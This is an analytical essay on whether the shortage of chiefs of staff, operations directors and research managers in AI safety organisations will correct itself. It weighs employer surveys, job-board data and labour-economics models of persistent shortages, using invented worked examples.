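# Will the shortage of operations and management staff in AI safety correct itself?

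## What the gap is and what self-correction would mean

AI safety aims to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as people losing control of a system or using one to help build a weapon. It began as a small research subject and is now a field with its own employers, donors and training courses. Many of those employers say they have more trouble finding people to run things than people to do research. They lack chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, programme managers and research managers. People in the field disagree about whether this shortage will end by itself as the field grows or last until somebody sets out to end it.

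A talent gap here means jobs that employers want to fill and can fund, but cannot fill with people they judge good enough. Jobs without a budget are a separate problem, a shortage of money. A job that draws four hundred applications can still be part of the gap if the employer would hire none of the applicants. The gap can also shrink without any new candidates if employers lower their standards.

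People in AI safety use "generalists" as shorthand for the staff the field lacks, who work in operations, organisation-building, and programme or research management. The word understates how specialised their work is, because running a payroll and running a fellowship are separate trades that people learn in different places.

### Employers, donors and headcount

An AI safety organisation is a nonprofit, a company team or a public body whose main work is reducing severe risks from advanced AI. *It’s still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez's November 2026 appeal to career-changers, lists some typical employers. METR, Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute test how risky AI models are. Encode and the Secure AI Project push for state laws in the United States. Developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own safety teams. Fieldbuilders recruit and train people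 for all the others.

Universities play a smaller role in AI safety research than an outsider might expect. Research on making AI act according to human values grew largely out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago, and until recently most academics thought it fringe. Companies and nonprofits now do a growing share of safety research because they have more resources than universities and can move faster, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. A research group inside a university can use the university's payroll, lawyers and personnel office, whereas a new nonprofit has to hire its own staff for this work or pay outside firms to do it.

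The best recent estimate of the field's size comes from *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. According to the guide, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. The 2025 figure is about a year old and probably too low by now. These numbers imply that the field grew by around 50% a year on average, though that rate is rough because "a few dozen" is imprecise.

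*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint by the journalist Parmy Olson, gives a narrower count of 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Olson got the count from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included temporary fellows and people paid bounties for finding bugs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still said the number was too low, but none of them offered a better one. Adding the 373 to the thousand would probably count some people twice, and neither figure separates managers and operations staff from researchers.

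Companies pay for their own teams, taxpayers pay for the public bodies, and nonprofits depend heavily on donations. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, also lists as funding sources employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, and the technology founders Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and suspects that the founders' wealth, too, depends heavily on AI. More money is coming. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expected many employees of AI developers to become very rich within months as their companies went public, and Chen notes that Anthropic has since gone public. 80,000 Hours, in a 2026 review of senior management and operations careers, reports that some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the coming years.

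Most of these employers, then, do not report a shortage of money. Rodriguez describes organisations that cannot find the right people to grow as fast as they need to, while funding is available for good projects. She works for 80,000 Hours, which has a reason to stress demand because it exists to steer people into such jobs and Coefficient Giving is one of its biggest funders.

### What the missing people do

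A chief operating officer (COO) helps to set an organisation's strategy and then builds the systems that carry it out, such as reporting lines, pay and hiring. In a small team, the COO may lead a hiring round or put on an event themselves. In a larger one, the COO hires a director of operations and delegates. A chief of staff supports a single leader, usually the chief executive. Some sit in on most meetings and manage the leader's inbox, while others run one part of the leader's work. One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that leading an important hiring round and drafting public statements mattered partly because it freed the chief executive for more urgent questions of strategy.

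Programme managers design and run fellowships, workshops, events and publications. They propose the aim, decide what would count as success, and do the organising. Research managers plan, support and oversee researchers' projects without necessarily doing the research. They set goals, review papers, handle logistics and keep people motivated. They need some knowledge of the science, but less than the researchers have.

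An unfilled operations or management post can limit how many other people enter the field. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a three-month fellowship for people who want policy jobs. According to 80,000 Hours, one round drew thousands of applications, while IAPS's search at the same time for someone to help run the fellowship drew only a few qualified applicants. A fellowship can admit only as many people as its staff can select, place and look after.

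Ordinary hiring works the same way. 80,000 Hours knows of a nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. Somebody has to write the job descriptions, read the applications, set the salaries and find managers for the new staff. Without a COO, the chief executive has to do that work or delay it.

### Hard and soft operations, context and alignment

People in the field divide operations work into hard and soft operations. Hard operations is specialist support such as finance, law and human resources, and it usually requires little knowledge of AI safety. For example, an accountant closing a nonprofit's books follows much the same rules whether the nonprofit studies AI or runs a food bank. Soft operations is programme, talent and general management, and employers usually want people who know the field for these roles. Someone choosing thirty fellows from two thousand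 applicants, for instance, has to judge which kinds of work will matter in three years, which a general management course does little to teach.

The need for knowledge of AI safety varies within jobs as well as between them. COOs almost always hand payroll and taxes to other staff or outside consultants and keep the strategic work. According to 80,000 Hours, that work draws on knowledge of the field in decisions such as which media outlets to work with, how to approach donors, how much public criticism to risk, and how to budget around a forecast of AI progress. Employers ask for less of this knowledge when the job is narrower, such as building a personnel or IT system. The need also varies by organisation. MIRI has a detailed worldview that affects all its work, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, has less of a house view.

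People in the field call this knowledge "context", meaning what someone has built up about AI safety, its organisations and its arguments. Mission alignment means caring about the organisation's purpose, which someone can do without already knowing the field. For example, a hospital manager who worries about AI but has never heard of METR has plenty of alignment and almost no context, while a consultant who reads every paper but would be just as happy working for anyone has plenty of context and almost no alignment.

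Hiring rounds often fail to distinguish knowledge of AI safety from interest in it, because application forms and interviews test both together. 80,000 Hours describes experienced professionals who fit the job on paper but are turned down at this stage with only a vague rejection. An employer can easily mistake unfamiliarity with the field's vocabulary for lack of commitment. This matters because the remedies differ. A newcomer can acquire context, although people in the field dispute whether a capable senior manager needs weeks or far longer to do so. It is much less clear whether anyone can teach a person to care. 80,000 Hours also describes a "chicken and egg" problem, in which recruiters want evidence of good strategic decisions about AI safety but outsiders have few places to make any.

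### Two views of what growth will do

Self-correction would mean that the ordinary choices of employers, workers and donors close the gap without a programme aimed at it. By 2026, people inside AI safety organisations disagreed about whether to expect this.

Optimists think the shortage is a temporary effect of the field's early growth. Much of the field came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and AI safety organisations hired from that small and fairly young circle. The field has since begun to outgrow that circle. As it becomes larger and better known, optimists expect it to naturally attract more senior people from more varied backgrounds, which would end the shortage.

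Pessimists point to how employers hire. If an organisation fills its posts through people it already knows, its new staff tend to know much the same people, so it can keep growing without reaching outsiders. Outsiders used to have one way round this, which was a fellowship connected with effective altruism that showed employers they cared about the problem and knew the basics. That credential now counts for less because AI safety is acquiring an identity separate from effective altruism, and nothing has clearly replaced the credential. On this view, the barrier will remain as the field grows. Older occupations overcame such barriers through professionalisation, which means developing recognised training, credentials, associations and careers, and AI safety management has very little of these so far.

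Both views are internally consistent and fit the current shortage of managers. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how the field's growth affects networks. If the optimists are right, outsiders should fill a larger share of senior posts as the field grows, and vacancies should fill faster. If the pessimists are right, employers will keep hiring from the same circle, and the number of long vacancies will grow with headcount.

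Asking individual employers will not settle whether the shortage is correcting itself. When a chief of staff moves from one AI safety nonprofit to another, the new employer can truthfully report that it has no shortage, but the field has as many vacancies as before.

### Judging whether the gap has closed

Self-correction has to be judged on three counts: whether the gap closes, how fast it closes compared with the field's growth, and at what quality. The first two are a matter of bookkeeping. Moves between employers cancel out, so across the whole field:

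empty posts next year = empty posts now + newly funded posts + people leaving − acceptable people arriving

Whether the gap closes depends partly on how fast the field grows, as an invented example shows. Suppose the field has 300 generalist posts, 30 of them empty. Over a year, employers fund 100 more posts, 20 people leave, and 110 acceptable people join. There are now 400 posts with 40 empty, so the gap is still 10% of posts despite the 110 hires. If 130 people had joined, 20 posts would be empty and the gap would have halved to 5%. A count of new hires or applicants therefore cannot show that the gap is closing unless it is compared with the number of new posts.

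How quickly the shortage must correct itself depends on how fast one expects AI to develop. Rodriguez thinks 2027 could be the last year in which most people can influence the outcome. She relays a calculation by Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving that a person who has a year and needs three months to change fields has nine useful months left, and loses more than a tenth of them with each month of delay. A labour market that takes ten years to correct itself is too slow by that reckoning, but it might be fast enough for someone who expects AI to develop over several decades.

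Quality is harder to observe, because vacancies can disappear for bad reasons. An employer may settle for a weaker candidate, move a reluctant researcher into management, or give up and cut the post from the budget. Each of these makes the gap look smaller than it is. Conversely, some apparent barriers may be useful selection, since a long and poorly marked route into the field may screen out people who would have done the job badly. Distinguishing these cases would require evidence of how the people hired later performed, and ideally of how those turned away did too.

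### What counts as intervention

Deliberate intervention is action by a third party to change the supply, training, matching or selection of staff across the field. A donor who pays for a course open to the whole field is intervening, while an employer that raises a salary or trains its own junior staff is making an ordinary choice.

Such interventions differ in strength. The weakest is publishing information about which jobs exist, what they pay and what they require. Matching is stronger, and connects particular people with particular jobs through advice, introductions or headhunting. Training is the strongest, because it prepares people who cannot yet do the job. 80,000 Hours publishes information in its career reviews and does some matching through its advice calls.

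Career information is hard to classify as either intervention or self-correction. For example, an operations director at a chain of schools might read a career guide, apply to be COO of an AI safety nonprofit and get the job. She and her employer both made ordinary choices, but someone wrote the guide, with a donor's money, to bring about choices like hers. Her case supports the pessimists if the guide counts as intervention, and the optimists if it is just part of the news that reaches people about a growing industry.

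The field's whole history has this ambiguity. 80,000 Hours reports that when Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project among the most important factors in how they chose their path. This doesn't tell us how many would otherwise have stayed away. The survey covered people already in the field, and Coefficient Giving itself funds fieldbuilding. A more useful figure would be the number of counterfactual placements, meaning hires who would not have entered comparable work without the programme credited with them. Even so, it would be hard to find a period of the field's recent growth when nobody was recruiting for it. If every guide and course counts as intervention, there is almost no period in which self-correction could have been observed, but if only training counts, the ordinary labour market gets credit for work that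 donors paid for.

It makes more sense to ask how much help it would take to close the gap. If it closes with none, the optimists are right. If it closes with information alone, they are nearly right, because capable people were willing to do the work but hadn't heard about it, and telling them takes little effort. If it closes only with matching, the people exist but employers can't find or recognise them. If it closes only with training, too few such people exist, and the field would keep advertising the same posts even if it became richer and more famous.

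## How large the gap is and which roles it affects

Nobody has published a count of the unfilled operations and management posts in AI safety. Organisations that train or advise job-seekers have collected testimony from employers, and a job board holds three years of adverts. Employers mostly agree on which jobs are hard to fill, but it is much less clear how many such jobs there are, or whether there is really a shortage of candidates.

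### What employers say they cannot find

In 2025 the career advisers at 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run leading organisations in the field. *Survey results* lists four kinds of people these employers had trouble finding: great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know AI safety. Chief of staff is the only management job on the list. 80,000 Hours did not publish how many organisations it approached or how many respondents named each kind of person, so it is unclear how many employers struggle to find chiefs of staff.

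In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours makes the stronger claim that in two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, the posts employers found hardest to fill were chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations, and senior programme or people manager. It does not name the grantmaker or give figures from either survey. If its own survey is the one from 2025, the published summary supports only the claim about chiefs of staff. The rest may come from answers that 80,000 Hours did not publish, but outsiders cannot check this.

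Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, reached a similar view after talking to about 30 senior leaders over six months. Their paper, *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026), lists the hardest roles to fill. These cover nearly every job in the field apart from research, including programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers, chiefs of staff, founders, communications specialists and senior operations people who also know a subject such as cybersecurity.

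Other evidence suggests that part of the shortage is in research roles. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It concluded that a lack of senior researchers who can supervise others is a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so employers wait for candidates who need almost no supervision. MATS sorts staff into Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda, Connectors, who create new agendas, and Amplifiers, who manage projects and support other people's research. Technical employers mostly wanted Iterators, though demand for Amplifiers was growing.

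An organisation's size affects which type it needs. In 2024, technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff already wanted Amplifiers more than Iterators, while safety teams at the big AI developers wanted Iterators more. This makes sense if a team of eight can manage itself and a large company already has managers. MATS describes its 2025 findings as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it spoke to few people in governance.

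80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reports that Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, called research management a substantial bottleneck and said the technical side of the field lacked executives. He thinks research managers are scarce partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* gives the same explanation for unfilled fieldbuilding jobs.

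BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, asked hiring managers at more than ten organisations what they needed. The managers wanted people who care about AI risk and can lead work without much help, according to BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. BlueDot illustrates this with profiles of an engineer, a research lead, a communications lead and a policy lead, but includes no profile for operations.

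These accounts describe a shortage of senior people at least as much as a shortage of managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of published material, found the same pattern within operations. Employers struggle to find heads of operations and chiefs of staff who are both experienced and committed to the mission, because most candidates are either committed but junior or experienced but not very interested in the mission. Zurek also looked for evidence of a shortage of leaders and founders, and found anecdotes but no systematic data.

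The sources are less independent than their number suggests, and the half a dozen reports that agree may reflect the views of a few dozen people who know one another. Zurek warns that much of the review rests on material from Kidd and MATS. 80,000 Hours passes on Kidd's views, and Kairos and Constellation cite 80,000 Hours. Most of the sources also have something to promote. Kairos and Constellation were announcing a residency for generalists, BlueDot ends by recommending its own course, and 80,000 Hours offers career advice. They may still be right, since people who place candidates for a living talk to more employers than almost anyone else.

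### What employers advertise

Job adverts are a better guide to who employers were trying to hire. From 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 adverts for work in AI safety and security. The board's staff tagged each advert with the main skills required, often more than one. The table compares all the adverts with the 349 for leadership jobs, identified by a word such as "chief", "head", "director" or "founder" in the title.

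| Skill | All adverts | Leadership adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52.4% |
| Strategy (a separate tag since mid-2024) | 12.2% | 27.2% |

The operations figure is too high because the board counted strategy jobs as operations until mid-2024. Applying the later ratio of operations to strategy tags to the earlier years lowers operations to about 15% of all adverts. This correction is rough, since the mix of jobs may have changed. The leadership column has the same problem, and no corrected figure exists for it.

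Employers rarely listed research among the main skills for a leadership job. This matters because so many people enter the field by training as researchers. But the tags on job adverts record only the most important skills, and a director at a technical nonprofit may well need to understand research even if the advert doesn't stress it.

Finance and law each appear in only 1.2% of the adverts. This fits the view that the shortage is not in specialist support, though small nonprofits may also buy such services from outside firms. At the big AI developers, 42 of 645 adverts (about 6.5%) listed operations skills, while almost half listed information security, so demand for operations staff comes mostly from other employers. Management appeared alongside research in 148 adverts and alongside operations in 153, so a large share of the managers that employers wanted were managers of research.

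A smaller snapshot supports the point about seniority. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open jobs in the public hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small, covers a single day, and leaves out employers whose hiring systems a program can't read.

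None of this measures a shortage. An advert shows that an employer wanted somebody, and it counts once whether the employer fills the job in a week or is still looking a year later. Research jobs could make up 43% of adverts and be easy to fill, while chief of staff jobs make up very few and are nearly impossible to fill. The count also misses jobs filled privately, probably including many senior ones, and it includes a reposted job twice but an advert for three people only once.

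To get from adverts to vacancies, one has to know how long jobs stay open:

posts open at any moment = posts advertised per year × average time to fill, in years

The board carried about 200 operations adverts a year, but that doesn't show how many jobs were open at once, which also depends on how long each took to fill. Assuming one job per advert, about 50 jobs would be open at any moment if employers took three months to fill each one, and about 150 if they took nine. Kairos and Constellation estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety, so 50 vacancies might be normal for a growing field, while 150 would mean a large part of the work had nobody to do it.

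### Many applicants and empty posts

Kairos and Constellation report that a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research job often attracts zero to five, even when hundreds apply. They define a qualified applicant as someone with strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. These figures come from their own experience and anecdotes from their network, and they don't identify the hiring rounds because they hadn't asked the employers for permission.

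Other employers describe a stronger applicant pool. One received 670 applications for a single special projects job. Another regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to go straight to the next stage. Yet some jobs that attract similar numbers of applicants stay open for months.

These accounts come from two rounds of interviews in 2026 with about 14 employers and recruiters and 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field. The interviewers approached around 20 organisations in the first round and heard back from 12. Most of the employers they reached in that round worked in fieldbuilding and governance, so technical organisations are underrepresented. The interviewers were themselves trying to move into AI safety, and they say this inclined them to see a gap. They met most of the 18 professionals through publicity for the first round, which probably attracted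 people who had found the process frustrating.

Part of the contradiction arises because people are talking about different jobs. Kairos and Constellation restricted their non-research figure to jobs that require more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides. They left out jobs that an outsider could do, which are presumably easier to fill. Their comparison with research therefore covers only the most demanding non-research jobs, and is of little use for judging how hard it is to hire a bookkeeper or an events assistant.

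Employers also set different standards, and a small change in requirements can greatly change how many applicants qualify. Two employers could therefore look at the same applications and truthfully report a shortage and a surplus. Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in five meets each of the three requirements, and that meeting one doesn't affect the chance of meeting the others. Of 670 applicants, about five would meet all three. If the employer dropped the requirement for knowledge of AI safety, about 27 would qualify.

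The requirements are correlated. People committed to AI safety are probably more likely to know the field, since people read about what they care about. Managers with long experience are probably less likely to know it, because most people with fifteen years in management spent them in other fields. An employer who insists on both long management experience and knowledge of the field will find far fewer candidates than multiplying the separate proportions suggests, which is what employers report about senior operations jobs.

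People also disagree about how much knowledge is enough. Several of the leaders in 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey thought that BlueDot's 30-hour course or a fellowship could be enough for jobs outside technical research, if the candidate was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. Kairos and Constellation expect more knowledge than that. If these leaders are right about most jobs, a week of study would eliminate some of the apparent shortage.

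Poor screening could produce the same pattern even if standards were sensible. Reading 670 applications at five minutes each takes 56 hours. One interviewee described spending 30 seconds on each, which would cut the total to under six hours but is too little time to judge a career. AI tools have made screening harder because applicants can use them to produce CVs that match the advert almost line by line. One recruiter met candidates who could not talk about the experience listed on their CVs.

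Screening can overrate some applicants and underrate others. One employer found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. A count of "apparently qualified" applicants would have included the first group, and a hurried reader would have left out the second person. The employer who saw 20 good candidates per round was judging them at an early stage, so far fewer may have been able to do the job. Employers may also be rejecting experienced outsiders whose careers they don't know how to assess.

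Finally, application counts exaggerate the number of people available. Suppose 400 people each apply for the same 25 jobs. Every employer reports 400 applicants, and the field receives 10,000 applications. If every employer finds only the same five people acceptable, each sees five good candidates, but at least 20 jobs stay empty. Nobody knows how much applicant pools overlap in AI safety, but the overlap is probably large, since job-seekers use the same few job boards.

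A reader responding to *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* described the opposite problem: if 300 to 500 people apply for each job and many are about equally good, the employer hires one and the others eventually give up and work elsewhere. That would be a failure to match people with jobs, and training more candidates would make it worse. It can't fully explain why some jobs stay empty, because an employer with many equally good candidates could hire one of them. But both problems could exist at once, with many juniors competing for a few entry-level jobs while senior jobs go unfilled.

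### The case against a general shortage

Some people think employers already have plenty of good candidates. Ball (2025) made this argument about effective altruism in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, after applying for about 25 jobs at organisations connected with the movement. Every job attracted hundreds of applicants, and one attracted more than 1,200. Ball thought most were ordinary jobs, in areas such as marketing and fundraising, that many applicants could have done well enough. He also thought employers could have avoided months of searching by calling a few people they already knew of.

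Ball's experience covers several causes and is limited evidence about AI safety in particular. The figure of 1,200 applications came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which is far better known than most employers in the field. One reader guessed that at least 800 of those applications were hopeless. An 80,000 Hours staff member who had run five hiring rounds there received between 91 and 137 applications in each.

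Still, Ball asks how much better an employer's first choice is than their second, which applicant numbers don't measure. If employers judge candidates badly, they could be causing a real talent gap themselves.

One reply to Ball cited a 2024 survey for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders in effective altruism. The leaders' median estimate of the difference in value between their first and second choices was $50,000 for junior hires and $225,000 for senior ones. The mean for senior hires was about $455,000, so a few leaders gave very high figures. If these estimates are right, an employer might sensibly leave a senior post empty for a while to get the right person.

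There are good reasons to doubt these estimates. Ball notes that only seven people answered. Another reader calculated that the gap was about a third of the total value of the job. If so, an employer should be nearly indifferent between having their first choice for about two-thirds of the week and their second choice for all of it, which seems implausible for most jobs. The leaders had also seen their first choices at work but could only imagine how the others would have done. If an employer repeated the same hiring round with different test questions, someone else might well come first.

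Animal Advocacy Careers, which recruits for animal charities, has better evidence of a real shortage, though in a different field. It classed roughly 380 of the about 3,000 jobs it advertised from 2021 to 2024 as high-impact. Employers had to post 18% of those jobs again, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The comparison is partly circular, because the organisation used known skill shortages to decide which jobs were high-impact. Its representative also agreed with Ball that the movement now had more talented people than important jobs for them.

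The most direct dissent within AI safety came from a leader at a small, established research organisation, who said in the 2026 interviews that finding operations staff was not one of its main problems. The organisation had filled its latest vacancy through a personal referral. This shows that the shortage isn't universal, though the hire may only have moved the vacancy to another AI safety organisation.

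The sceptics are most convincing about junior and mid-level jobs that need little knowledge of the field. Hundreds of people want these jobs, and no source shows employers struggling to find a competent marketing assistant. The sceptics are less convincing about senior jobs that combine management with knowledge of AI safety, because Ball's argument is about people who can do ordinary jobs decently, while the employers who complain most want somebody who can run an organisation and help set its strategy. The claim of a shortage across all operations and management work is therefore too broad. A shortage of senior staff is plausible, but almost all the evidence for it comes from employers and from people who sell solutions to them.

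### What would measure a shortage

Employers already hold most of the records needed to test that claim, the simplest being time to fill. If chiefs of staff take nine months to hire and researchers at the same organisations take three, that suggests chiefs of staff are scarcer. But an employer's own process can also make hiring slow, even when suitable candidates are available. One professional in the 2026 interviews went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Recording separately how long it takes for an acceptable candidate to apply and how long the employer then takes to decide would help distinguish scarcity from a slow process.

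A record of failed searches would include posts that an employer abandons or gives to a reluctant researcher, which an average time to fill leaves out. Counting repeated adverts, as Animal Advocacy Careers did, is an easier substitute, and the AI safety job boards could do the same.

Tracking runners-up who get a job because the first choice turned it down would test whether employers' standards justify leaving posts empty. If the runners-up do about as well after a year as first choices in similar jobs, employers gain very little by holding out. If they do much worse, strong candidates really are scarce. A single organisation hires too few people for this comparison, so several would have to combine their results and agree on how to judge good work.

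Pay offers are the easiest of these figures to collect, since many adverts include them. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a chief of staff job at 80,000 Hours at £93,000 to £121,000 in London and $116,000 to $170,000 in the United States. In 2026 Koehler, also of 80,000 Hours, advertised eight jobs at the organisation at between $90,000 and $253,000 and called staff capacity one of its biggest bottlenecks. A single offer is weak evidence of scarcity. Comparing offers for the same job over several years with those for researchers would show whether employers are bidding against one another. If offers rose quickly and the posts stayed empty, there would probably be too few candidates. The shortage might exist only at the salaries employers have chosen to pay if offers barely changed.

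## Whether pay and funding draw in enough people in time

### How higher pay should close a gap

In the standard economic account, a shortage ends because employers compete for staff. Suppose fifty organisations each want a chief of staff, but only thirty suitable people will do the job for $130,000. Twenty employers have an empty post, so some offer more, and employers that already have a chief of staff raise pay to keep them. At $160,000, several operations directors at hospitals and software companies decide they can afford to move. A few employers decide that a chief of staff isn't worth $160,000 and divide the work among other staff. Pay stops rising once there are as many suitable people who want the job as posts employers still want to fill.

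On this account, an employer who complains of a shortage may be offering too little. *How to Define Labour Shortage*, by Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, gives the example of Ferraris, which are never in short supply for anyone willing to pay enough. It cites research which found that Russian firms complaining of a labour shortage paid lower wages and didn't raise them in response. The blog post *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages* quotes a similar remark from 1958 by the economists Armen Alchian and Kenneth Arrow, that people who can no longer afford as much of something as they used to buy tend to call this a shortage. An AI safety nonprofit that loses its operations director to an AI company may be in the same position.

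Higher pay also does little good if employers and candidates can't find or recognise each other. Economists describe this with a matching function, which gives the number of hires from the number of people looking and the number of vacancies. One simple form is:

hires per year = m × √(job-seekers × vacancies)

Here m measures how well the market matches people with posts. Suppose 400 people are looking for work and the field needs 100 hires a year. If m is 1, 25 vacancies are enough. If m is 0.5, perhaps because employers can't tell which applicants are good, the field needs 100 vacancies to make the same number of hires. To get back to 25 vacancies through higher pay alone, the field would have to increase the number of job-seekers from 400 to 1,600. A low m would fit the reports of AI safety posts that draw hundreds of applications and stay empty.

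### Why a shortage can last while pay rises

Many economists doubt that a shortage of skilled workers can last for years. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* argues that the idea contradicts labour market models and years of research. *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) describes one way such a shortage could last. American employers had complained about a lack of engineers and scientists for much of the period since the Second World War. Arrow and Capron attributed the shortage to demand that kept rising while pay caught up slowly. By the time employers had raised pay enough to fill the previous year's posts, they wanted still more engineers.

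A simple linear version of the model has one equation. Let X be the excess demand, meaning the posts employers want to fill at current pay minus the suitable people willing to take them. Then:

dX/dt = g − aX

Here g is the number of extra posts employers would want each year if pay stayed at its starting level, and a is the share of unfilled posts, X, that pay adjustment removes each year. When X is small, growth adds more unfilled posts than pay adjustment removes, so X rises until the two are equal, at X = g/a.

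For illustration, suppose g is 60 posts a year, a is 0.5, and the field starts with no excess demand. About 47 posts are unfilled after one year and 76 after two, and the number eventually settles at 120. At that point, growth adds 60 unfilled posts a year and higher pay removes 60, either because someone takes the job or because the employer decides to do without. Each employer's vacancy disappears after two years on average, but new vacancies keep the field's total at 120.

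Something similar seems to have happened in Germany. Köllő and colleagues describe a study of employers there from 2007 to 2012 that found skill shortages were usually brief at any one firm but persisted across the economy, apart from a break during the financial crisis.

*Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958), a companion paper, shows what determines *a*. In a single market, it depends on how fast employers raise pay when posts are unfilled, and on how many unfilled posts a given rise removes. To continue the illustration, suppose that every extra $1,000 in salary attracts two suitable people and leads employers to drop one post. For *a* to be 0.5, pay must rise by about $167 a year for each unfilled post. With 120 unfilled posts, it rises by $20,000 a year. But the salary that would fill every post is also rising by $20,000 a year, so actual pay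 stays $40,000 below it, a lag of two years.

If employers reacted twice as fast, the shortage would halve to 60 posts and pay would be only $20,000 too low, but pay would still rise by $20,000 a year. Arrow proves that the long-run rate of pay growth depends on supply and demand, not on how fast employers react. Rapidly rising salaries for chiefs of staff would therefore be good evidence that demand was growing, but little evidence of whether the gap was closing.

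Arrow also shows that pay can rise in an occupation where demand isn't growing, if employers elsewhere compete for the same people. For example, an AI safety nonprofit with no plans to expand could have to pay more to keep its COO because AI companies were hiring managers.

Whether growth adds a fixed number of posts or a fixed percentage makes a large difference. If employers want 60 more posts every year, 120 empty posts become a smaller and smaller share of the field. If the number of posts wanted at starting pay grows exponentially at rate r, the number of unfilled posts grows with it, and tends towards a constant share of those posts:

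share unfilled = r / (r + a)

The table shows this share for different rates of growth and adjustment. The growth rate in the middle row is close to the average rate at which the number of people in AI safety grew from 2017 to 2025.

| Growth in posts wanted | Slow adjustment (a = 0.5) | Faster (a = 1) | Fastest (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% a year (r = 0.2) | 29% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% a year (r = 0.41) | 45% | 29% | 17% |
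| 100% a year (r = 0.69) | 58% | 41% | 26% |

If growth stopped, the gap would halve in about 17 months with slow adjustment, 8 months with faster adjustment and 4 months with the fastest. The actual speed of adjustment for AI safety managers is unknown.

The percentages count every post employers would have wanted at the original salary, including those they later gave up, so an employer that doubles its plans every year wouldn't actually have 58% of its posts vacant. Employers also stop advertising posts they don't expect to fill, so a nonprofit that hoped to grow from 40 people to 80 might reach only 50 and advertise just two jobs. In Hungary, according to Köllő and colleagues, more than 80% of industrial firms complained of a labour shortage, but reported vacancies came to barely 2%.

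The model supports the optimists' claim that pay fills posts. But because the field is growing, it doesn't support the view that the whole gap will close. That would require slower growth or faster adjustment. Even if growth stopped completely, removing 90% of the gap would take more than four and a half years in the slow case.

Economists have disagreed about whether American engineers were scarce. Köllő and colleagues report that Blank and Stigler, writing two years before Arrow and Capron, compared engineers' pay with other people's and concluded that supply had grown faster than demand since 1929. Arrow and Capron gave a good explanation of how a lasting shortage could arise, but employers' complaints aren't enough to show that one exists.

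### When people take years to train

Arrow's equations assume that people respond to higher pay immediately, but some occupations require years of training, which can produce a shortage followed by a surplus. Freeman studied this pattern in 1976 in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* explains it with the example of NASA, whose creation in 1958 suddenly increased the demand for engineers.

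No new engineers could graduate for about four years, so pay jumped and employers complained of a shortage. More students then chose to study engineering because of the high pay. When they graduated, pay fell and people began talking about a glut. Fewer students then chose engineering, and four years later pay rose again. On a graph of pay against employment, these changes form a cobweb shape.

In an invented example, 1,000 engineers earn $100,000 each, and employers then want 60 more at that salary. Each extra $1,000 in pay makes employers want two fewer engineers and attracts one more student, who graduates four years later. Since nobody new is available at first, pay jumps to $130,000. That attracts 30 students, and when they graduate, pay falls to $115,000. The lower pay attracts fewer students, so pay later rises to $122,500, then falls to $118,750, and gradually approaches $120,000.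 The swings shrink because employers respond to pay more strongly than students do, and they would grow if students responded more strongly.

Freeman's pattern depends on students choosing a career based on today's pay and ignoring what others are about to do. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, tested this on American engineers by comparing several assumptions about what students use to predict their pay, including current pay alone, past pay, and estimates of future pay. According to the National Academies, they concluded that students look ahead, which should make the swings smaller than Freeman's model predicts. They also found that enrolment was very sensitive to career prospects.

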